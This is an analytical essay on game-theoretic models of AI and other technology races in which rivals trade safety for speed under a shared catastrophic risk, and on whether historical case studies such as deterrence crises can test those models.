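# Whether historical episodes can test models of risky technology contests

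## What race models with a shared catastrophe predict

A technology race is a competition in which several states or firms pursue the same invention and the first to get it gains much more than the others. In some races, one competitor could harm all of them, including the winner, by letting a pathogen escape, deploying a weapon that malfunctions or building a computer system that nobody can control. Since about 2013, economists, political scientists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races, mostly with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. They use these models to study when rivals will cut safety to win, even though a disaster would ruin all of them.

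The AI race is still under way, so modellers look to the past for signs that real competitors behave like those in their models. Their usual example is the first atomic bomb, and some begin with physicists' fear that the 1945 Trinity test might ignite the atmosphere. They also cite missile programmes, the race to orbit and Soviet work on biological weapons. Whether such episodes can test a model, rather than just illustrate it, depends on what the model predicts.

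A race model with a shared catastrophe is a formal model in which rivals compete for a prize and the effort to win raises the chance of a disaster that harms all of them. Nearly all the predictions from these models are directional, meaning that they state whether one quantity rises or falls when another changes, but not its level. Economists call such predictions "comparative statics". For example, a model might predict that safety falls when hostility rises, but a safety value of 0.4 in that model is not meant to be a figure anyone could find in a laboratory's records.

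### Contests and shared risk

In economics, a contest is a situation, such as a lawsuit or an election campaign, in which several parties spend effort they cannot get back to try to win a prize. An ordinary auction is not a contest in this sense, because only the winner pays. If two collectors bid £60 and £50 for a painting, the lower bidder keeps the £50. In an all-pay auction, both pay their bids but only the higher bidder gets the painting, so the lower bidder loses £50. An all-pay contest works the same way, with effort in place of money.

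Real contests also involve luck. Modellers handle this with a contest success function, a rule that turns each side's performance into a chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use a common one. If the two sides perform at levels k₁ and k₂, side 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m = 1, 73% when m = 10, and over 99% when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the better performer always wins.

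In an all-pay contest, each party bears the burden of its own effort. In race models with a shared catastrophe, the bid is a cut in safety. In the simplest of these models, only the winner's cut matters, because only the winner uses the technology, but that cut endangers everyone. A loser's own safety choice therefore has no effect on the danger it faces. Economists call the part of a danger that falls on others an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) computes the weight of this externality in an AI race separately from the weights of impatience and the contest for the prize.

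### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Most later work refers back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. It models n teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is random, with every value between 0 and some maximum μ equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

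A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's technology works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins instead of it. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret an enmity of 0.4, for example, to mean that a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors note that enmity could exceed 1 for teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's win, but they leave that case aside.

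Now suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, and suppose that the leader chooses safety s. The laggard (the competitor that is behind in the race) can still win, but it has to make up the gap by being less safe, so it must set its own safety a hair below s − Δ. Its options are then:

- Overtake. It wins, and its payoff is the chance that its technology works, which is s − Δ.
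- Let the leader win. Its payoff is (1 − e)s.

The laggard gains by overtaking if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader can choose any safety level up to Δ/e without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. It has no reason to choose less, since it wins anyway and less safety would only endanger its prize. The leader's safety level is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if the lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity e.

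With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the laggard would have to drop to safety 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. Conceding gives it half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting safety further. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity stays at 0.5 and the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety. If the two teams are level, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

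This leaves both teams worse off than if both had kept to complete safety. At enmity 0.5 and lead 0.2, the leader's payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. Under complete safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. Neither team can reach that outcome alone, because a leader that takes more precautions gives the laggard a chance to overtake it.

The lead is random in the model, so Armstrong and his co-authors average over all possible draws of capability. With n teams and μ at most e, the average probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). For two teams with μ = 0.5, this is 67% at enmity 0.5 and 83% at enmity 1. The probability falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than risk-taking in deciding who finishes first, and teams gain little by skimping on safety.

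A promise to give away part of the winnings can have the same effect as lower enmity between rivals. Bova and his co-authors study a "windfall clause", under which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose the promise covers half the prize and every team values the donations as much as it would value winning. Enmity of 0.5 then acts like enmity of 0.25, and a lead of 0.2 supports safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The model predicts that anything that narrows the gap between winning and losing makes the race safer.

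### Laggards, leaders and safer technology

In every model that includes enmity, more enmity either raises risk or leaves it unchanged. The models disagree about how the gap between competitors affects risk. In Armstrong's formula, risk rises as the laggard catches up, and safety falls to zero when the competitors are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over many rounds and finds that catching up can reduce risk.

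In the model, two states learn about a technology at an uneven pace, moving by chance from a low level of knowledge to a middle level and then to mastery. In every round, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version is riskier, but mastery removes the risk. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, while losing the contest lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

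A laggard at the low level has no well-understood version to fall back on, so it can either wait and hope to learn or gamble. Its choice depends on its enmity towards the leader and the chance that its inferior technology would work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* proves that, under certain conditions, the product of these two quantities determines the outcome. If the product is high, the laggard gambles. If it is lower, because the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back until it has caught up. If it is very low, nobody takes any risk. According to the paper's published abstract, when hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, the shared risk falls if the laggard draws level.

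A state that catches up benefits in this case because knowledge has grown in the meantime, so it can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better. In Armstrong's model, teams play a single round with fixed capabilities, so gaining ground does not make a team safer.

A second, counterintuitive result in the same paper is that making a technology safer can lead states to use it more recklessly, an effect known as risk compensation. In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage of the race if doing so carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster per attempt. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back. Above about 20%, the leader can hold back too, and if the two draw level they deploy only the weaker version. An engineering advance that cut the risk per attempt from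 21% to 16% would move both states from caution to full deployment and raise the overall chance that the race ends in disaster. Further improvement from 16% would lower that chance, since the states would already be deploying everything they have. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who deploy their most powerful versions even at higher risk.

These figures describe the safest outcome the model allows for each set of numbers. Some of the same races have other, riskier equilibria (combinations of choices in which neither side would change its choice alone).

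### What rivals know about each other

The authors of *Racing to the Precipice* called it surprising that information made their race more dangerous. They solved the model three times: for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own; for teams that know only their own; and for teams that know everyone's. Ignorance of everything is always the safest condition, because no team knows whether a cut in safety would make the difference. The order of the other two varies. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

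| Weight of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (corner-cutting counts for a lot) | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 (capability dominates) | 0% | 8% | 16% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. Such a race ends with a reckless winner only if every team has drawn a low capability, which becomes very unlikely as the range of capabilities widens. If every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from near ties, which remain fairly common even when the range is wide. This difference explains why *Racing to the Precipice* generally warns against too much information, and why it makes an exception when enmity and μ are both low, where open knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge.

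Armstrong makes the strong assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax it by using the contest success function above. They keep the rest of the set-up, for two states, and recover Armstrong's result of Δ/e in the limit of infinite decisiveness. Away from that limit, public information can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Two states may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or drop precautions to get ahead if they learn that they are close. In moderately decisive races the reduction in competition is the larger effect, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. The order reverses only in highly decisive races. In their main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

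How far states cut safety depends on how much a cut improves their chance of winning. Suppose two states know that they are level. In a very decisive race, a tiny cut is enough to win, so each undercuts the other. Once luck plays a larger part, the same cut helps little, and both quickly restore their precautions. States that are unsure of their rival's position adjust more slowly.

Greater decisiveness also raises risk in its own right whenever states do not know their rivals' capabilities. When states do know them, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that risk is higher at the highest extreme of decisiveness than at the lowest. In their simulations of this case, risk climbs steeply as decisiveness increases, then dips slightly at very high values. They infer that states should be more willing to put safety first early in a programme, when nobody knows whether more effort will bring results.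 They also extend the model to races in which the loser runs dangerous trials too. Each side then benefits less from its own care, so both take less care.

The outcome also depends on how quickly each firm learns what its rival is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can see each other's progress and respond to it. If each firm's newest work stays hidden until release, a firm that breaks an informal truce can build up a lead before the other notices. The paper shows that, for a middle range of danger, mutual restraint can survive only up to a maximum delay. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), treats the decision to stop as irreversible. In that model too, slow news lets the race run further, and very slow news makes it possible for both firms to continue until disaster strikes. But faster detection does not always help. If each firm is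 only partly confident that the other is rational, quick detection means it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, which can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once.

"Information makes races more dangerous" and "transparency makes races safer" often describe different situations. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how able their rivals are and then choose once, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn what their rivals have done and can still react.

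### How large and how likely the disaster is

Common sense suggests that a bad enough disaster would frighten everyone into caution. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, denies this for one kind of race. Two players are about to deploy a technology worth V. Deployment costs I, the technology proves safe with probability π, and a catastrophe costs each player D. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

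- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as leading has a higher expected payoff than following. Both payoffs include the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when the player compares them. The player therefore deploys when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), a condition that does not depend on D.

Suppose the winner takes all (S = 0), deployment costs 10 and the chance of safety is one half. Each player then deploys once the technology is worth more than 20, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only if the technology is worth more than 20 + D, where D is the loss from a catastrophe. If D is 100, then at any value between 20 and 120 both players rush to deploy something that they expect to leave them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 leaves the lower limit at 20 and raises the upper limit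 to 1,020. Tan concludes that even a smaller disaster along the way, a "warning shot", would not slow such a race.

The size of the catastrophe matters again if a player thinks itself safer than its rival. If it puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 0.5 and the rival's at 0.4, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 50, its trigger drops from 20 to 10. The more such a player fears disaster, the sooner it deploys, to keep the technology from a rival it considers less safe.

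The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy if this player does not, and that the disaster is equally likely either way. Other models do not assume this. Tan contrasts such a race with a nuclear standoff, where a state that refrains from striking first may avoid war altogether, so a more terrible war does deter. In Armstrong's model, the laggard can overtake the leader only by being less safe, so the size of the disaster matters, though it enters through enmity. If winning is worth 10 to a team, a rival's victory 0 and a disaster −10, then the rival's victory is half as bad as the disaster when both are compared with winning, and enmity is 0.5. If the disaster is −90 instead, enmity falls to 0.1, and a lead of 0.2 is then enough for complete safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find directly that expected safety rises, or at least does not fall, as the average harm from a disaster increases.

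Fudenberg and Koh instead vary the hazard rate, the probability of disaster per unit of time. A disaster in their model always permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge improves at a steady pace g. The hazard begins once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard rate, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, these are 0.5 and 1.

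Below the lower cutoff, restraint cannot last, because each firm does better by racing whatever the other does. Above the upper cutoff, all-out racing cannot last, because a leader gains by pausing even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, either pattern can last, depending on what the firms expect of each other. At the same level of danger, they will race if each expects the other to race, and keep pace with safety if each expects the other to do so. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both widen the range in which restraint is possible.

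These economists and Tan are closer on the probability of disaster than on its size. Halving the chance of a safe deployment in Tan's formula, from 0.5 to 0.25, doubles the trigger from 20 to 40. But the trigger rises because the prize becomes less likely, and the players would behave the same way if failure caused them no loss beyond the cost of deployment.

### The number of competitors

Adding teams makes Armstrong's race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that the winner is one of the weak teams that take risks. When all capabilities are known to everyone, at enmity 1 and μ = 0.5, the average chance of disaster rises from 83% with two teams to 92% with five.

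*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most human mental work.) If the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In the model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, all of them race even though each expects to end up worse off. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three teach: a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so each has nothing to lose by staying in and trying to come first. This result is close to Tan's suicide region, though it is derived differently. Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner.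 Whether it also makes the technology more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level, and with few firms extra resources can improve safety.

### The predictions and the evidence each would need

Few of the quantities in these models are physical facts that an investigator could measure afterwards. Enmity depends on how a competitor ranks outcomes. Decisiveness affects choices through how much competitors believe a small lead is worth. Choices also depend on risk belief, the probability of disaster that a decision-maker assumed at the time, which may differ widely from the true probability. Testing each prediction also requires a record of the precautions that competitors took or skipped, since this is the behaviour the models are meant to explain.

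| Prediction | Models | What a historian would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Greater enmity raises risk | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues | How bad each side thought a rival's victory would be, compared with a disaster; precautions before and after relations changed |
| Sharing the prize lowers risk | Bova and colleagues; Tan | What the loser could expect to receive; whether the competitors believed the promise |
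| A smaller known lead makes the leader less safe | Armstrong and colleagues | The gap in capability; what each side knew of it; the leader's precautions |
| A laggard gambles only if it is hostile and close enough, and grows more careful on catching up | Stafford and colleagues | The laggard's enmity; its chance of winning with what it had; the riskiness of what it deployed before and after drawing level |
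| Making a technology safer can invite more reckless use | Stafford and colleagues | The danger of a given version before and after the improvement; which versions the competitors then used |
| Knowing rivals' capabilities raises risk, except at low enmity and low μ | Armstrong and colleagues | What each side knew about its own and its rivals' capability, and when; how much corner-cutting could gain; precautions before and after it learned more |
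| Public information is safer than private, except in highly decisive races | Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same record of knowledge and precautions; how much each side thought a small lead was worth |
| More decisive races are usually more dangerous | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Beliefs about how surely extra effort would bring victory, at successive dates; precautions at those dates |
| Slow discovery of a rival's progress makes restraint harder | Fudenberg and Koh | The delay between a rival's advance and its discovery; whether restraint held |
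| The size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy | Tan | The damage that decision-makers expected; whether they thought the rival would deploy anyway, and how safely; their choice after the estimate changed |
| A costlier catastrophe makes competitors safer | Emery-Xu and colleagues | The damage that decision-makers expected; precautions after the estimate changed |
| A low hazard permits only racing, a middle one either racing or restraint, and a high one rules out all-out racing | Fudenberg and Koh | Risk beliefs; the speed of safety work; what each side expected the other to do |
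| Spreading the same resources over more competitors shifts effort from safety to speed | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The number of serious competitors; their total resources; how each divided its budget and staff |

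## Whether a case study can test a formal model at all

Even if a historian gathered everything in the last column of that table, some scholars would deny that a detailed study of one episode can count for or against a formal model. Political scientists debated this at length over nuclear deterrence. As with technology races, the theory was abstract, and the evidence came from a few tense episodes and from what leaders said about them.

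### The 1989 dispute over deterrence

Deterrence theory assumes that a would-be attacker compares what it expects from attacking with what it expects from not attacking. A defender deters it by making attack the worse option. The theory is deductive, meaning that its conclusions follow from assumptions about rational choice. By the 1980s, several scholars had studied crises in detail and concluded that leaders often did not behave this way. The journal *World Politics* published a symposium on the dispute in January 1989.

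Achen and Snidal (1989) defended deterrence theory in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*. They considered case studies essential for finding the right variables and for suggesting patterns that a theory should explain. Loose rules about what counts as evidence help with that work, but in their view also make case studies useless as tests. They called the existing "tests" of deterrence hopelessly biased, partly because of how scholars had chosen which crises to count. Fearon (2002) later traced this problem to the way states select themselves into disputes.

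Achen and Snidal also objected to evidence about what leaders were thinking. They disagreed with each other about whether leaders really calculate expected gains, but agreed that the theory requires only that leaders behave as if they did. A diary that contains no such calculation therefore does not refute the theory. They distrusted leaders' accounts of their own reasons, too. A test that relies on reported preferences assumes that the reports are accurate, so if it fails, either the theory or the reports could be wrong.

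Two replies came from people who had written the case studies. In *Rational Deterrence Theory*, Lebow and Stein (1989) listed four things that deterrence theorists generally assume about would-be attackers: that they choose means rationally, take risks for gain, face no constraints at home, and know whether they are the challenger or the defender. Lebow and Stein argued that such attackers are uncommon in history, and that some leaders calculate in the way the theory describes but still act against its predictions.

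Lebow and Stein also complained that deterrence theorists never say where the theory applies. In May 1967, Egypt's minister of war estimated that Egyptian forces could handle an intervention by the US Sixth Fleet on Israel's side. They asked whether such a strange belief puts the case outside the theory or counts as a miscalculation that the theory failed to predict. If nobody has settled this in advance, a defender of the theory can pick the convenient answer afterwards. A defender can also rescue the theory by adding a gain or loss that makes an odd decision look rational.

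Race models can be rescued in the same way. If a laggard gambles when a model predicts caution, the modeller can conclude that the laggard's enmity was higher than anyone thought. The only way to prevent this is to estimate enmity from evidence other than the gamble, such as what the laggard's leaders wrote about the rival beforehand.

George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, replied that Achen and Snidal's theory could not predict the outcome of any individual case, because nobody had specified how to measure its terms. They also stressed equifinality, meaning that different causes can lead to the same outcome, so two failures of deterrence may have little in common. Similarly, a laboratory might skip a safety trial because it fears a rival, is short of money or has careless staff, and a count of skipped trials would not distinguish these causes.

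The two camps were closer than their language suggests. Achen and Snidal conceded that analytic theory cannot do without case studies, and George and Smoke were quick to quote them. Achen and Snidal objected to narratives that lacked rules for drawing inferences, while George and Smoke objected to a theory that lacked rules for applying it to cases. A modeller who cites the atomic bomb in a paragraph or two can be criticised on both grounds.

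### Whether the assumptions have to be realistic

If a historian shows that a race model misdescribes the people in it, how much this matters depends on the purpose of the model's assumptions. In *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models* (2016), Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine describe two opposite views. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we should judge a model only by its predictions, because its assumptions were never meant as accurate descriptions. On this view, it does not matter whether real competitors rank outcomes as Armstrong's teams do, as long as safety falls when enmity rises, as the model predicts.

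Lorentzen and colleagues object that Friedman's standard cannot separate two models that explain the same facts, and does not help repair a model that predicts badly. For example, if two rivals in a race both cut safety, their behaviour would fit Armstrong's model, in which a close laggard compels the leader to do so. It would also fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the same rivals might have held back if each had expected the other to. Only evidence about what the rivals expected could tell the two models apart.

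*Analytic Narratives*, a 1998 book, gives the opposite answer. In it, five scholars applied game theory to single historical developments, including the coming of the American Civil War and the politics of medieval Genoa. One of their criteria was that a model's assumptions should "fit the facts". Levi and Weingast later set out the procedure in *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*. The researcher first writes a narrative that identifies the main players, their preferences, their choices and the rules they faced, then models their interaction, and finally evaluates the model by its directional predictions and other testable implications.

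In *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (2000), Bates, Greif and their three co-authors defend their book. They admit that they have an approach rather than a settled method, but they say a model must be rejected if the narrative has to appeal too often to forces outside the model. One of their own cases shows how hard this rule is to apply. A chapter on England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 explains it by a conflict over public finance between the crown and the elite. Bates and colleagues accept that one could name three other processes that came together that year: the birth of a new heir, a threat to disenfranchise most of the elite, and the marriage of the king's possible successor to the Dutch ruler. They still treat the fiscal conflict as the most important, because it motivated both the king and the Dutch prince who replaced him. They do not say how many outside forces would have led them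 to reject the model.

Elster (2000) reviewed the book in "Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition", attacking, among other things, its assumptions that people act rationally and that groups are unitary actors. The objection to unitary actors applies equally to models in which "a state" picks a level of safety. Lorentzen and colleagues think this type of criticism is unproductive by itself, because every theory simplifies and so has assumptions that do not quite fit the facts.

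### Models as maps

*Modernizing Political Science* (Clarke and Primo, 2007) argues on logical grounds against testing models at all. If a model's assumptions are true, its predictions must also be true, so there is no need to test them. If the assumptions are false, the predictions may be true or false, so a successful prediction does not show that the assumptions are right. A failed prediction does show that an assumption is wrong, but the modeller already knew that, since nobody believes, for example, that a state is literally one person. Checking the assumptions directly would only confirm that some are false.

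Clarke and Primo prefer to think of a model as a map. In *The Modeling Enterprise in International Relations* (2013), they give the example of an old Boston subway map. Someone who deduced from it that Mattapan is south of Braintree, and then checked, would find the opposite, but passengers could still use the map to reach their stop. For Clarke and Primo, a map is an object, so it is neither true nor false and should be judged by whether it is useful for a given purpose.

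Their 2007 article lists five purposes for models: giving insight into a whole class of problems, organising known facts, suggesting new questions, exploring causal mechanisms and forecasting. Only forecasting models have to predict well. For example, one theory predicts that two competing parties will both adopt the median voter's position. Real parties usually do not, but political scientists have learned a great deal about elections from the theory. Johnson takes a similar view in *Models-As-Fables*, comparing models to fables, which people use as aids to thinking.

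*Models Conceptual and Predictive*, a reply to Johnson, illustrates the idea with the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Experimenters found that people cooperate more than the game predicts. On the fable view, that result may be irrelevant, because the game shows what follows from certain preferences and rules, whether or not the people in a laboratory have those preferences. Race models can be defended in the same way, as most of them explore a mechanism and make no forecast.

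Clarke and Primo's logic holds against anyone who wants to prove a model true. But modellers who cite the atomic bomb usually need only to show that fear of a rival led particular people to accept more danger. That claim is about an event and is either true or false. Clarke and Primo allow for this kind of inquiry, since they accept that evidence can show which of several rival explanations is strongest. Lauderdale (2012), reviewing *A Model Discipline*, the book in which they developed the argument, found its larger points compelling but disagreed about what to demand of theoretical models.

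A model's usefulness can also depend on whether its predictions are right. A subway map that led passengers to the wrong station would fail by Clarke and Primo's own standard. Similarly, someone who uses a race model to advise governments on whether to disclose their progress needs to know whether disclosure makes a race safer or more dangerous. If the model gets the direction of that effect wrong, it isn't useful for that purpose.

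### Which simplifications matter

Lorentzen and colleagues look for a position between these extremes. They agree that all models are, strictly speaking, false, but think evidence can show whether a model is a useful guide to a particular setting. They also point out that modellers already use history this way. They found 182 articles with formal models on international relations or comparative politics in six leading political science journals between 2006 and 2013. Of these, 128 included some empirical material, and 72 of the 128 included qualitative evidence, which averaged two and a half pages.

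Their rule is that anyone criticising an assumption should offer a replacement that fits the case more closely and significantly changes the model's conclusions. The first condition keeps the discussion tied to the case, and the second rules out objecting merely because a model simplifies.

One of their examples is a dispute about "audience costs", the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. Models of audience costs assume that voters punish the inconsistency itself, whatever they think of the policy. Snyder and Borghard examined crises in which democratic leaders had backed down, and found that voters punished the leaders only if those voters had wanted war. This criticism satisfies the rule because, without the disputed assumption, the model adds little to the simpler account that leaders follow public opinion. Fearon, who developed the original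 model, replied that the leaders might still have been more popular if they had never made the threat.

The rule applies differently to different predictions of the same race model. When luck can decide the winner, as in the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Armstrong's general warning against open information no longer holds in moderately decisive races, but the model still predicts that more enmity means more danger. A historian who shows that luck mattered in a past race therefore undermines the warning about information but not the prediction about enmity.

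Another weak point is Armstrong's assumption that teams choose only once. In a model with many rounds, a laggard catching up can have the opposite effect. If historical evidence shows that competitors kept learning and revising their plans, that is a reason to prefer the model of Stafford and colleagues for that episode.

### Process tracing

Lorentzen and colleagues recommend process tracing, which tests a proposed cause by checking, step by step within one case, whether the implied events happened and whether people acted for the implied reasons. It suits formal models because a modeller has to specify who chooses, in what order, with what information and with what aims. Historical records might confirm or contradict each of these. A statistical test, by contrast, usually shows only whether two quantities move together.

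A study by Haggard and Kaufman, which Lorentzen and colleagues describe, shows why the intermediate steps matter. In one influential model, democracy collapses in unequal countries because the rich want to escape the taxes that the poor vote for. Haggard and Kaufman found seven collapses of democracy in highly unequal countries between 1980 and 2000, but they found evidence in only two that elites had acted to prevent redistribution. Inequality and collapse might still be correlated, but the model's explanation would be wrong in most of these cases.

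Process tracing can also show how decision-makers saw a gamble. Goemans and Fey studied Germany's decision in January 1917 to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, which made the United States more likely to enter the war. In their model, leaders with weak support at home accept a lower overall chance of winning in exchange for a higher chance of a decisive victory, because only a decisive victory would keep them in office. Speeches, reports and records of armistice negotiations showed that German leaders worried they would lose their positions after a modest peace. A race modeller would need similar evidence that the leaders of a lagging competitor knew they were taking a dangerous shortcut and took it because of what defeat would mean for them.

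The result of testing a formal model against a case study depends heavily on how the historian measures the quantities in the model. In a study of the Korean War, Slantchev measured the balance of power by the number of troops in the area. China had almost 70% of them in September 1950 and as little as 57% in October. In Slantchev's model, a clear Chinese threat would therefore have deterred the United States from advancing in September but not in October. Lorentzen and colleagues point out that other reasonable measures give different answers. If one counts China's whole army of more than five million against all US forces in Asia, China could still have deterred the Americans in October. If one allows for American superiority in armour and aircraft, China could not have deterred them even in September. The lead in a technology race is just as hard to measure, since a project can be ahead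 in theory and behind in production.

The first two columns below summarise their checklist, and the third applies it to a technology race.

| Topic | Advice | In a technology race |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Keep them separate from the model's implications; ask whether changing one would change the conclusions | Whether the prediction survives if luck can decide the winner |
| Causal process | Look for the intermediate steps that the model implies | Whether the leader learned that the laggard was close before it relaxed its precautions |
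| Alternative explanations | Look for evidence that separates them from the model; offer an alternative when challenging a model | Whether a laboratory dropped a trial because of a rival or to save money |
| Measurement | Measure key variables carefully, in several ways, and explain the coding | The lead in months, in working prototypes and in production capacity |
| Participants' words | Use them as evidence of beliefs, but remember that people also speak strategically | Letters about the rival's progress, with attention to who was meant to read them |
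| Fit with the model | Choose cases that match its key assumptions | A race in which one side's failure could have harmed everyone |
| Choice of case | Look for cases in which the model and its alternatives predict different things, and in which participants probably left relevant records | A race in which the gap between the rivals closed and minutes survive from before and after |

Fewer episodes fit the model closely enough to test it than one might expect. The race to orbit had rivals and a prize, but a rocket that exploded mostly hurt the side that launched it. The race can therefore show how competitors trade safety for speed in an ordinary contest, but not what they do when one side's failure would also ruin its rivals.

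### How much one document can prove

Lorentzen and colleagues describe each piece of evidence as moving confidence in a model up or down in a "loosely Bayesian" way. Bayes' rule makes this exact. The odds that a hypothesis is true, after one sees a piece of evidence, are

odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a historian wants to know whether fear of a rival led a laboratory to skip a safety trial, and initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. The historian then finds a memo in which the laboratory's director writes that the trial must be dropped because the rival is close. If the chance that such a memo would exist is, say, 60% if fear of the rival was the cause and 6% if it was not, the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds that fear was the cause therefore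 rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and the probability rises from 50% to about 91%.

Now suppose that the director was writing to the ministry that paid for the project. Talk of a rival helps to win funds, so the director had a reason to claim there was a race whether or not there was one. The chance of finding such a memo without the race mechanism might then be 40% instead of 6%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and the probability rises only to 60%. The same memo is weaker evidence here because the director stood to gain by writing it, which is Achen and Snidal's complaint about self-reports. Such documents still have some value, but a historian has to investigate the author's motives before counting one as strong evidence.

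More documents help only if they are independent. Five independent memos, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability from 50% to 88%. If all five came from the same director to the same ministry, they would share one motive, and the last four would add very little.

The absence of a document is also evidence, though often weak. With the original figures of 60% and 6%, finding no memo in a thorough search would lower the probability from 50% to 30%. But if directors rarely put such things in writing, the figures might be 6% and 0.6%. Finding a memo would still raise the probability to 91%, but finding none would lower it only to 49%. According to Lorentzen and colleagues, Gartzke and Lupu made a similar point in the dispute over audience costs. They argued that critics should not have treated leaders' failure to admit to a strategy as evidence that they had none, since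 few leaders would want to admit trying to make a war hard to avoid.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, and historians will disagree about them. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially gave the race hypothesis a 20% chance would give it 71% after reading the stronger memo. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes the historian ask how likely the document would have been if the hypothesis were false, which is easy to forget when a story is persuasive.

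The 91% also applies only to one trial at one laboratory. It is not the probability that Armstrong's model is a good guide to races in general, and it does not establish a directional prediction. To see whether safety falls as enmity rises, a historian needs to compare safety at two or more levels of enmity, either at different dates in the same race or in different races.

### Illustration, plausibility check and test

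Much of the confusion about historical examples arises because authors do not say what their examples are for. Lorentzen and colleagues quote a paper in which the economists Acemoglu and Robinson call their case studies "necessarily speculative" and then, on the same page, claim "direct historical evidence" for their mechanism. A historical example can serve at least three purposes, which require different amounts of work.

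A case study used as an illustration helps readers picture an abstract model, but the author picks the episode because it fits, so the fit is not evidence for the model. A plausibility check looks for at least one real case in which the mechanism operated. The check could fail, because the records might show that people acted for other reasons, but passing it only shows that the model deserves more study. A test compares the model with a named alternative in a case where the two predict different things.

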